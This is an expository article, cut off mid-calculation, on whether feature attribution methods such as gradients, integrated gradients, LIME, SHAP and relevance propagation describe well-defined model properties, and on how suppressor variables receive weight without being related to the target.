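# Whether feature attributions describe well-defined properties of a model, and the suppressor-variable problem

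## What a feature attribution is, and what would make it a property of a model

A feature attribution is a number that expresses how important one input, or feature, is to a machine-learning model. Features might be floor area and number of bedrooms for a model that estimates house prices, or pixels for a model that sorts photographs. A local attribution concerns a single prediction, such as how much floor area added to one house's estimated price, while a global attribution concerns the model as a whole. The methods that produce attributions belong to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complicated models understandable to the people who build, use or regulate them.

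People use feature attributions for different purposes. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists several: checking that a cancer diagnosis rests on the tissue a radiologist would point to, catching a model that responds to a watermark in the image, finding associations that science has missed, and telling a rejected loan applicant what to change. One number per feature may not be able to serve all these purposes, and whether it serves any of them depends on what it measures.

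### Function, parameters, data and target

Mathematically, a trained model is a function f that takes the features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns an output f(x). Here is a deliberately simple one for house prices, in euros:

f(x) = 50,000 + 2,000 × (floor area in m²) + 10,000 × (number of bedrooms)

When people talk about "the model", they often confuse this function with three other things. The parameters are the stored numbers a computer uses to evaluate the function. The example has three, and anyone can work out the function from them, but in a neural network many different parameter settings can compute the same function. The data distribution is how often each combination of floor area, bedrooms and price occurs among real houses. The target is the real-world quantity the model's builders want to predict, here a house's sale price, as distinct from the estimate f(x).

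The weight of 2,000 on floor area is an exact property of the function. Increasing the area by one square metre, with the number of bedrooms fixed, raises the output by 2,000 for every house. Adding a 15 m² bedroom changes both features, so it raises the output by 40,000. The sale price need not rise by the same amount. The extension may take up garden space, which the model has no feature for. Large houses may also have sold for more partly because they are on richer streets, in which case the weight on floor area includes some of the price of the street. Reading 2,000 as the market value of a square metre is therefore a claim about the target, which the function alone does not justify.

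### The common methods, one formula each

Attributions are easiest to define for linear models. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls the definition canonical for these models, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives two versions of it, with the weight wⱼ as the global attribution of feature j and the product wⱼxⱼ as the local one. If the example model values a house of 120 m² with four bedrooms at 330,000, floor area has a global attribution of 2,000 and a local attribution of 240,000.

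A non-linear function has no single weight per feature, and the methods differ in what they put in its place. The gradient is the slope of the output at the given input, and equals wⱼ when f is linear:

∂f/∂xⱼ, evaluated at x

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages that slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ (a reference input, such as a black image) to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

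IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies z of the input with random parts removed, runs f on them, and fits a simple model g, usually linear, whose weights are the attributions:

minimise over g: Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z′ records which parts the copy retains, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises a complicated g.

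Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. They need a value function v(S), a rule for what the output is worth when only the features in a set S are known, and they credit feature j with its average gain over all orders in which the n features could arrive:

φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which sets v(S) to the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. SHAP can approximate this expectation by treating the features as independent. For a linear model with independent features, feature j's attribution is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), where E[xⱼ] is the feature's average. If the average house has 100 m² and three bedrooms, the house above gets 40,000 for floor area and 10,000 for bedrooms.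 These add up to 50,000, the difference between its estimate and the average estimate.

Permutation importance is global. One shuffles the values of a feature among the cases, which cuts its link with everything else, and sees how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as a ratio that they call model reliance:

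MR(f) = (expected loss with the feature shuffled) / (expected loss with the data intact)

The loss measures prediction error, so a reliance of 1 means that shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means that shuffling doubles it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, finally, is specific to models made of layers, such as neural networks. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and redistribute it backwards, so that the relevance Rₖ of a unit k goes to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation aᵢ times the connecting weight wᵢₖ):

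Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

These formulas depend on different information. A gradient depends only on the function and the input. SHAP also depends on the distribution of the features, relevance propagation depends on the parameters, and only permutation importance depends on the target. Even the simple house-price model shows the difference. Suppose its typical (root-mean-square) error is 60,000 and its errors are unrelated to floor area. In a city where floor areas have a standard deviation of 30 m², shuffling them triples the mean squared error, a reliance of 3. In a town of near-identical terraces, where the standard deviation is 10 m² and the errors are the same size, the reliance is about 1.2, although the weight on floor area is 2,000 in both places.

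### Four questions to ask of an attribution

*Would two implementations of the same function get the same number?* Sundararajan and colleagues built a pair of tiny networks to test this. Both consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ only where x₁ is below 1, and both outputs are zero there, so f and g are the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, each returns 1. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. The relevance formula above gives 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. The networks differ only in where they subtract the 1, which no experiment on inputs and outputs could reveal. The relevances are therefore not a property of the function. This need not be a defect, since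 an engineer debugging the network may well care about its internals.

*Do the stated inputs determine the number, or does it also depend on an unstated choice?* Floor area got 240,000 from the product of weight and value and 40,000 from SHAP. Both are correct, but the first compares the house with one of zero square metres and the second with an average one, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot tell which comparison was made. Relevance propagation leaves more open. Bach and colleagues define it by a conservation rule, that the relevances in each layer must add up to the output, and they show with a linear classifier that several formulas obey it. One formula divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term, which for the example house gives about 283,000 to floor area and 47,000 to bedrooms. Another spreads the constant of 50,000 equally over the features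 and gives 265,000 and 65,000. The conservation rule allows both, but Bach and colleagues prefer the second because the first always gives every feature the same sign as the output.

With LIME, even repeated runs can differ because the altered copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports sources of uncertainty in it that users should not overlook. The user also has to choose how fast π(z) falls off with distance and how many features g may contain. Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces all local methods of this kind to five such choices (value function, reference, path, perturbation distribution and conservation rule) and concludes that no method is free of assumptions. Still, a number that depends on a baseline is a definite property of the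 function together with that baseline, provided someone reports the baseline.

*Does the available evidence identify it?* In statistics and causal inference, an estimand is the exact quantity that a reported number should measure, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask whether an estimand is identifiable, meaning that the evidence rules out other values for it. A model's gradient is trivially identifiable if one can run and differentiate the model. Model reliance is also identifiable. Fisher and colleagues define it over the whole population of cases and separately give an estimator for a finite sample. The market value of an extra square metre is not identifiable from sales records in which big houses cost more. Size may raise prices, but the records fit equally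 well if rich streets have both bigger houses and higher prices. No computation on f can distinguish these explanations, because f itself comes from those records.

Fisher and colleagues stress that several models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. How much one fitted model relies on floor area therefore does not show how much floor area is needed to predict prices well. The researchers propose reporting the range of reliance across all models that predict well.

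An attribution can be exact, stable and identified without answering the reader's question. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor who sees this can decide whether to trust the prediction. LIME estimates how deleting symptoms from records like this patient's changes the model's output. Whether the symptoms indicate flu is a question about the target, and the attribution answers it only if the model has correctly learned how symptoms relate to flu, which is what the doctor wanted to find out.

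In their other, stronger example, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which come from the message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues then found that the word occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which belong to the atheism class. Establishing that the dataset was faulty took both the attribution, which showed that the output responds to the word, and the counts, which explained why.

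Haufe and colleagues make the same point with three people who have different questions about one model. A developer wants to know which features the function ignores, in order to drop them. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring decision, and a physician wants to know whether a clinical model relies on features without biological relevance. The developer's question is about the function alone, but the other two also concern how the data were generated. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about that process, and that authors rarely state these assumptions.

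### Methods without an estimand, and what axioms can do about it

Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that several popular methods are "purely algorithmically defined", meaning that no formal problem is stated first, so the method ends up defining the problem it solves. On this view, Ribeiro and colleagues never say which features would be correct for LIME to highlight.

The criticism fits some methods better than others. It fits relevance propagation, whose inventors say that their definition is neither an algorithm nor the solution of an objective with a distinct minimum, and that it may admit different results. Taken literally, it is too strong for LIME, whose cost function has a minimum once the user has fixed the sampling, the weighting and the penalty. Permutation importance has an estimand in the full statistical sense. Joshi and colleagues find an implicit estimand for the whole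 family, either the local sensitivity of the output or a contribution relative to a baseline or perturbation scheme that the analyst picked, and they add that such choices "are not properties of the model". So the quantity usually exists, but it is not derived from something a reader wants to know, and the criticism holds there. Without that derivation, there is no standard outside the algorithm by which an attribution could be wrong.

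Designers of attribution methods have looked for such a standard in axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have, because attributions are hard to test empirically. Sundararajan and colleagues found that experiments could not tell them whether a strange attribution came from the method, a misbehaving model or unnatural test inputs, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) also connects the appeal to axioms with this difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this axiom. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is zero even though the output has changed by 1. Relevance propagation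 fails another axiom, implementation invariance, which requires that equal functions get equal attributions.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that enough axioms may leave only one method. Lundberg and Lee prove such a uniqueness theorem for Shapley values, but it assumes a rule for what a missing feature means, and the axioms do not supply that rule. Methods that satisfy the same axioms can also disagree. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of zero for both features and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole increase, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point after the baseline on the straight line to the input. Shapley values credit each feature with half, because the output changes only when the second feature is switched from its baseline value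 to its input value, and each feature is second in one of the two possible orders. Both methods satisfy sensitivity, implementation invariance and symmetry, and both sets of attributions add up to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who defend integrated gradients, concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

Haufe and colleagues accept axioms of this kind as sanity checks but deny that they define correctness, and the example supports this view. The axioms also involve only the function, the input and the baseline, not the target. Sensitivity requires a method to credit a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output, even if the feature has no association with the sale price. The best possible model can give weight to such a feature, called a suppressor variable, because it cancels noise in another feature.

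## How a feature unrelated to the target earns a weight

### Horst's pilots

Psychologists discovered suppressor variables while testing people for jobs. They predicted an outcome, such as success in training, from a weighted sum of test scores, and chose the weights by regression. In 1941 the American psychologist Paul Horst noticed that a score with no correlation with the outcome could still improve the prediction if it correlated with the other scores. He called such scores suppressors because, as *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) explains, they suppress variance in the other scores that is irrelevant to the outcome. Mendershausen had described much the same thing in 1939 and called it a "clearing variate".

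Horst's best-known example, from 1966, concerns pilot selection. Technical ability correlated with pilots' navigational skill, but verbal ability barely did. Yet adding verbal ability to a regression substantially improved its predictions of navigational skill, and the weight on verbal ability was negative. The usual explanation is that a written test of technical ability also rewards people who read well. If two candidates get the same technical score, the weaker reader probably has more technical ability and is therefore likely to be the better navigator.

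The arithmetic is short. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the regression weights for two features in terms of three correlations, for variables on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1. Write r₁ and r₂ for the correlations of the features with the target, and r₁₂ for their correlation with each other:

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

β₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

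If r₂ is zero, β₂ equals −r₁r₁₂ / (1 − r₁₂²), which is nonzero whenever r₁ and r₁₂ both are. In an invented example with r₂ still zero, technical score correlates at 0.4 with navigational skill and at 0.5 with verbal ability. Technical score then gets a weight of 0.53 and verbal ability a weight of −0.27, and adding verbal ability raises the share of variance explained from 16% to 21%.

Adding the suppressor also raises the weight of the technical score from 0.4 to 0.53. This improves prediction but can mislead anyone who reads the weight as a causal effect. If the score and the candidate's skill as a navigator both merely reflect aptitude, the score does not cause the skill, and 0.53 is further than 0.4 from the true effect of zero. Researchers in causal inference call this bias amplification and advise leaving such variables out, while textbooks on psychological testing have long advised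 including them.

### Definitions that disagree

*Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) restates Horst's definition of a suppressor as a variable that has no correlation with the outcome, correlates with the other predictor, and increases the variance that the regression explains. In 1974, Conger proposed a wider definition, under which a suppressor is any variable whose inclusion increases the regression weight of another, whether or not the suppressor itself correlates with the outcome. Present-day usage is closer to Conger's. For example, *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* (Allison, 2022) describes a suppressor effect as a coefficient that gets larger when the analyst adds another variable.

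*Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* distinguishes three kinds of suppression. In classical suppression, which is Horst's case, the suppressor has zero or nearly zero correlation with the outcome. In negative suppression, the suppressor's weight has the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome. In reciprocal suppression, both predictors correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other.

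Friedman and Wall put these varieties on one graph. They hold r₁ and r₂ fixed, both positive and r₁ the larger, and let r₁₂ take every possible value, which produces four regions. With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.2, the features explain 25% and 4% of the variance when used separately, 29% in total, and the formulas above give these regions:

| Correlation between the features | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Variance explained together |
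|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.2 | More than 29% |
| 0 to 0.4 | Below 0.5 | Between 0 and 0.2 | Less than 29% |
| 0.4 to 0.69 | Above 0.5 | Negative | Less than 29% |
| Above 0.69 | Above 0.5 | Negative | More than 29% |

Under Conger's definition, suppression occurs at every correlation between the predictors except those between 0 and 0.4. Reciprocal suppression covers only the negative correlations, and negative suppression only those above 0.4. Under Horst's definition, no case in the table counts as suppression, because x₂ has a correlation of 0.2 with the target. *supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) lists ten earlier works whose definitions each correspond to one of Friedman and Wall's regions.

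"Suppressor" could name either a kind of variable or a role that a variable plays. Ludlow and Klein (2014), in *Suppressor Variables*, distinguish variables that researchers test as suppressors from variables that turn out to act as suppressors in a particular regression. The formulas support the second reading, that it is a role, since x₂ can move from one region to another just because the analyst pairs it with a different x₁.

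The debate about feature attribution mostly concerns Horst's strict case, where the feature has no association with the target but improves prediction. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the revised version of their 2024 paper, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that the feature improve prediction. They define a suppressor as any feature that is uninformative itself but statistically related to an informative one. Such a feature automatically improves prediction in a linear regression, but it may not in other models. For example, suppose the target y and a nuisance n are unrelated, each is 0 or 1, and x₁ = 2y + n. A model that checks whether x₁ is at least 2 gets every case right, so adding n as a second feature can't improve it, even though n is related to x₁. Unless the text says otherwise, the cases below all meet the strict definition, including the requirement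 that the feature improve prediction.

### Cancelling noise exactly

In the simplest example there are two classes, and the target z is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ records z plus some noise η, and the feature x₂ records only the noise:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

A classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than guess, since the noise is the same in both classes. A classifier that sees only x₁ makes mistakes whenever the noise is large enough to hide the signal. If z is 1 and η is −1.7, for example, x₁ is −0.7 and points to the wrong class. But x₂ is then −1.7, and x₁ − x₂ is exactly 1. The same holds in every case:

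f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z

So the perfect model has weights of 1 and −1, and gives the uninformative feature as much weight as the informative one.

That equality depends on the chosen scales. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) lets the signal enter x₁ with a coefficient a₁ and the noise enter x₁ and x₂ with coefficients d₁ and d₂. The weights that recover the target are 1/a₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂). With a₁ = 1, the weight on x₂ is −10 if x₂ records the noise at a tenth of the scale on which it enters x₁, and positive if the noise raises one feature and lowers the other. Since x₂ is unrelated to the target, neither the size nor the sign of its weight reflects a relation between them.

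In one medical example, a physiological marker would indicate a disease perfectly if its normal level did not differ between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately, but a clinician who sees the weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

### Two features with imperfectly shared noise

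Real measurements seldom share exactly the same noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore analyse a more general case, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had introduced in a 2014 paper on brain imaging:

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The two noises are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. They are independent of z, so x₂ is still unrelated to the target.

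The best way to use x₂ is to predict the noise in x₁ from it. For normally distributed noises, the best prediction of η₁ is c·(s₁/s₂)·x₂. Subtracting this prediction from x₁ leaves

x₁ − c·(s₁/s₂)·x₂ = z + remaining noise,

where the remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²) and is independent of x₂. Nothing more can come from x₂, because it is independent of both terms on the right. The optimal classifier, meaning the one that makes the fewest errors, therefore looks at the sign of this difference, and its weights are proportional to

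(1, −c·s₁/s₂).

The weight on x₂ is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated.

In one setting, Wilming and colleagues use variances s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The optimal weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, are about 0.70 and −0.71. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution. With x₁ alone, the classifier errs when the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.89, shifts the feature by more than 1 in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is about 87%. Accuracy is 50% with x₂ alone and about 97% with both features, because combining them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.54.

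The optimal linear rule is unique apart from its overall scale, so any linear model that ignores x₂ loses ten percentage points of accuracy. The weight on x₂ is therefore not caused by too little data or careless training. Haufe and colleagues point out that a non-zero weight can belong to a suppressor even in a sparse model, which is trained to use few features. A penalty on the number of features removes those that contribute little to accuracy, but x₂ contributes a lot.

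Wilming and colleagues also show that ranking the features does not solve the problem. With c = −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, the optimal weights are about 0.44 for x₁ and 0.90 for x₂, so the suppressor has about twice the weight of the informative feature. Accuracy is about 84% with x₁ alone and 95% with both.

This example is weaker than it looks, because it depends on units. The feature x₂ varies little, so it needs a large weight to have much effect. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, the usual way to make weights comparable, gives 0.62 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂. With these two features, the suppressor's scaled weight is always smaller in magnitude than that of x₁, since their ratio is |c|·s₁/√(1 + s₁²), which is below 1.

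With more features, the suppressor can outrank the informative features even after rescaling. Suppose ten features each record z plus the same noise η plus an independent error of their own, and an eleventh records η alone. The noise and the errors all have a standard deviation of 1. The optimal rule averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh, with weights of 0.1 each and −1. After rescaling, each informative feature has a weight of 0.17 and the suppressor still has a weight of 1 in absolute size. The conclusion about rankings therefore holds, but the two-feature example is not enough to show it.

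### An informative feature with no weight

The reverse also happens. A feature can be closely associated with the target and get no weight in the optimal model. To see this, let x₂ carry some signal too:

x₂ = εz + η₂

Within each class, the part of η₂ that η₁ predicts is c·(s₂/s₁)·η₁, and the rest is an independent error e. Since η₁ equals x₁ − z, one can rewrite x₂ as

x₂ = c·(s₂/s₁)·x₁ + (ε − c·s₂/s₁)·z + e.

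If ε equals c·s₂/s₁, the middle term vanishes, and x₂ is a rescaled copy of x₁ with extra noise. It then adds no information about z beyond what x₁ provides, so its optimal weight is zero. In the setting with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this happens at ε ≈ 0.63. A classifier using only x₂ could still classify about 81% of cases correctly.

For other values of ε, the standard formula for two normally distributed classes with means (1, ε) and (−1, −ε) and the same covariances gives weights proportional to

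(s₂² − ε·c·s₁s₂, ε·s₁² − c·s₁s₂).

An appendix by Wilming and colleagues has weights that do not change with ε, but it assigns the second class a mean of (−1, ε), with the wrong sign on ε. The corrected formula gives the following results in the same setting, where x₁ alone always reaches 87%:

| Signal in x₂ (ε) | Accuracy of x₂ alone | Optimal weights of x₁ and x₂ | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
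| 0 | 50% | 0.70 and −0.71 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.79 and −0.61 | 91% |
| 0.63 | 81% | 1 and 0 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 0.58 and 0.82 | 88% |

As x₂ becomes more informative by itself, it at first adds less to a prediction that also uses x₁, because subtracting it from x₁ now removes some of the signal along with the noise. At ε = 0.3, high values of x₂ go with the class z = 1, yet its weight is negative. Psychologists call this negative suppression. It matters in practice because real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, and a small association does not remove the effect.

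The row with a weight of zero matches the boundary at 0.4 in the table of correlations above, where the weight of x₂ changes from positive to negative. A developer can drop x₂ there without losing anything, as long as x₁ is available. But a scientist would be wrong to conclude from the zero that x₂ is unrelated to the target, and a hospital that relied on it might pay for an expensive test x₁ without realising that a cheap test x₂ would do almost as well.

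### Why it happens: x₁ is a collider

Both results come from the difference between marginal and conditional association. A feature has a marginal association with the target if the two are dependent when the other features are ignored. It has a conditional association if they are dependent among cases with the same values of the other features. A suppressor has only a conditional association, while the informative feature with zero weight has only a marginal one. An optimal model uses all its features together, so the weight it gives a feature depends on the conditional association.

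Two unrelated things can become related when a third is held fixed. The example with perfectly shared noise shows this most clearly. Among the cases where x₁ is 0.5, either z is 1 and the noise is −0.5, or z is −1 and the noise is 1.5. The noise therefore determines the class within this group, although it is independent of the class across all cases. The same is true for any other value of x₁.

Statisticians call x₁ a collider, which is a variable with two causes whose arrows meet in it:

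z → x₁ ← noise

Holding a collider fixed makes its causes dependent, because if one contributed less to the fixed value, the other must have contributed more. The classifier is the same whether x₂ causes the disturbance or is a second measurement of it.

Horst's pilots fit the same pattern, although the target does not cause the test score in that example. Technical aptitude affects both the score and the pilot's later skill at navigation, while verbal ability affects only the score. The score is therefore a collider between aptitude and verbal ability. Among candidates with equal scores, those with lower verbal ability tend to have more aptitude and so navigate better, which is why verbal ability gets a negative weight.

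Wilming and colleagues contrast a suppressor with a confounder, a variable that influences both the target and another feature. A confounder produces a marginal association between those two even if neither affects the other, and holding the confounder fixed removes the association it produced. Their example in image classification is a watermark. A model that relies on a watermark may fail on new images that lack it. A suppressor has no association with the target that could disappear this way, but the model does depend on the suppressor's relation to the noise staying the same. Either feature can get a large weight, and the weight does not show a developer which kind it is.

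### One function, two roles

It might seem that a closer look at the model would reveal whether it uses a feature as evidence or to cancel noise. In general it cannot, because the same function can do either. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

and suppose first that the target y and the feature x₂ are independent, and that x₁ = y − x₂. This is another example from Haufe and colleagues. The sum x₁ + x₂ equals y exactly, and the only purpose of x₂ is to remove itself from x₁. Now suppose instead that x₁ and x₂ are independent of each other and that y = x₁ + x₂, as when the features are a household's two incomes and the target is their total. The sum again equals y exactly, but here each feature supplies a separate part of the answer.

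The two cases have the same function, weights and perfect accuracy, but the data differ. If the two independent quantities in each case have a standard deviation of 1, x₂ has a correlation of 0 with the target when it cancels noise and 0.71 when it adds evidence. The correlation between the features is −0.71 in the first case and 0 in the second. Anyone with a sample of inputs can therefore tell the cases apart, even without the targets, but no experiment on f alone can do so, however many inputs one tries. Activation patterns, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed in 2014 as a replacement for the weights, use this additional information about the data.

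Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples make it doubtful what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Separating two kinds of change makes the meaning more definite. If someone enters a larger x₂ into the model and leaves x₁ as it was, the output rises by the same amount in both cases. The model uses x₂ in this sense, which depends only on the function. If x₂ increases in the real world, the result also depends on whether x₁ changes with it. Where x₁ = y − x₂, x₁ falls by the same amount and the output stays the same. With two independent incomes, x₁ doesn't change, so both the output and the true total rise.

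Blood pressure and age are the everyday example that Haufe and colleagues offer. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, and yet a model may need age because normal blood pressure rises over a lifetime. Some invented numbers make this concrete. In one clinic, healthy patients have an average pressure of 100 plus half their age, the disease adds 20, and individuals vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10. Half of the patients have the disease at every age. A pressure of 135 is then typical of an ill 30-year-old and of a healthy 70-year-old. The optimal model diagnoses the disease when

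pressure − 0.5 × age − 110

is positive. This score is on average 10 for ill patients and −10 for healthy ones, whatever their age. Age has a negative weight, but older patients are no less likely to be ill.

In a second clinic, pressure does not depend on age. It averages 125 in healthy patients and 145 in ill ones, again with a standard deviation of 10. The disease is rarer among older patients here: 88% of the clinic's 30-year-old patients have it, 50% of the 50-year-olds and 12% of the 70-year-olds. Yet the formula for the probability of disease given pressure and age is the same as in the first clinic, where pressure rises with age, and so is the optimal diagnosis for every patient. A doctor who learns that age counts against the diagnosis might infer that older patients have the disease less often. She would be right in the second clinic but wrong in the first, and she can't tell which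 one she works in without looking at its patients.

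## What each attribution method reports for a suppressor

### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues, in their paper on linear benchmark data, argue that people often take an attribution as a sign that the feature is related to the target, and they propose a requirement that would make this conclusion safe. They distinguish two sets of features. The first contains the features that influence the model's output, which in a linear model are those with non-zero weights. The second depends only on the data, and contains the features that have a marginal association with the target:

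F = { j : p(xⱼ, y) ≠ p(xⱼ) p(y) for some values of xⱼ and y }

Here p(xⱼ, y) is the probability of a feature value and a target value occurring together, and the product on the right is that probability if the two were independent. A suppressor is in the first set but not in the second. Wilming and colleagues want attribution methods to mark only features from the second set as important.

Haufe and colleagues state this as a property that a method either has or lacks, the statistical association property. If eⱼ is the attribution of feature j, the property is

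eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent.

An attribution indicates importance if it is non-zero or, when it comes from a finite sample, if it differs significantly from zero. The property requires every feature given importance to be associated with the target, but not the converse, so a method that gives every feature zero has it. It also doesn't constrain the size or sign of an attribution if the feature is associated with the target. But it is meant to hold for every data distribution, so one counterexample with two features is enough to show that a method lacks it.

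No calculation is needed for the large group of methods that use only the function and the input. The function x₁ + x₂ predicts the target perfectly both when x₂ is a household's second income and when x₂ is noise that also entered x₁ with the opposite sign. Such a method must return the same attribution in both cases, so it can give the noise zero, as the property requires, only if it also gives the income zero. The same argument works for any linear model with at least two non-zero weights, because for each of its features there is some data distribution in which that feature only cancels noise. These methods can therefore have the property only if they give zero to every feature of every such model.

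### The example and the input

The rest of the methods need numbers. Wilming and colleagues, in their theoretical paper, derived the attributions of about a dozen methods for the example with imperfectly shared noise, where x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the optimal rule is the sign of

f(x) = 0.703x₁ − 0.711x₂

Local methods also need an input, which here is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The baseline for both features is their average, zero. The suppressor strongly affects the prediction for this input. Given only x₁ = 1, the probability of the class z = 1 is 92%. But x₂ = 1 implies that noise has probably raised x₁ by about 1.01, slightly more than the full value of x₁. The output is therefore 0.703 − 0.711 = −0.008, and the probability drops to 48%.

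### Methods that return the weights

The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so it gives 0.70 to x₁ and −0.71 to x₂ at every input. Integrated gradients multiplies this constant slope by the distance from the baseline, which is 1 for both features, so the attributions are the same. Wilming and colleagues print a formula for integrated gradients that contains the squares of the feature values and would halve both attributions. That formula can't be right, because Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the attributions add up to the change in the output, which is −0.008 here, and the formula's attributions add up to half of that.

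SHAP with marginal expectations treats the features as independent. Its attributions for a linear model are wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), and since both averages are zero, it gives the same pair of numbers. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as one feature varies and the others keep their overall distribution, is a straight line for each feature. At a value of 1, the lines reach 0.70 and −0.71. Both methods use each feature's distribution separately, so they ignore the correlation between the features, which is the reason x₂ has a nonzero weight.

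If LIME removes a feature by setting it to zero, the output for an altered copy of the input is 0.703z₁′ − 0.711z₂′, where each z′ is 1 if the copy keeps that feature and 0 if not. This function is linear, so without a penalty LIME's simple model g reproduces it exactly, however the user weights the copies. If LIME instead draws its copies from a normal distribution around the input, the weights in g are approximately proportional to the gradient, according to a result by Garreau and von Luxburg that Wilming and colleagues use. If the user allows g only one feature, LIME would select the suppressor, by a narrow margin.

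In a single-layer model, relevance propagation divides the output in proportion to the terms wⱼxⱼ, so each feature's relevance is its own term. Lundberg and Lee note that the method implicitly uses zero as the reference value throughout the network. Using an estimate of the noise as the reference instead gives x₂ no relevance. The pattern methods build on this idea.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would get a different prediction, usually the nearest one. The boundary between the two predictions is the line f(x) = 0, and the shortest way to a line is perpendicular to it, which here means along the weights:

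x* = x − f(x) × (0.703, −0.711)

The formula has no denominator because the squares of the weights sum to 1. The point (1, 1) is almost on the boundary, so each feature moves by only 0.006 to reach it. From (1, 0), the nearest boundary point is (0.51, 0.50), so x₂ must change slightly more than x₁. A patient who took this as advice would try to change a feature that has nothing to do with the disease. The point Wilming and colleagues give for x* is in general not on the boundary, but they are right that the suppressor changes.

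The result depends on the distance measure. The calculation above uses Euclidean distance, which treats all directions equally. Under the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the features' variances and correlation, the nearest point differs from the original input only in x₁.

### Shapley values with conditional expectations

One might expect SHAP to do better if it takes the correlation into account. Its value function is then the average output among cases that share the known feature values. For the input (1, 1), the values are:

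- With no features known, the average output is 0.
- With only x₁ known, the average of z is 0.92 − 0.08, or about 0.85, so on average 0.15 of x₁ is noise. Cases with that much noise in x₁ have an average x₂ of 0.10, and the value is 0.703 − 0.711 × 0.10 ≈ 0.63.
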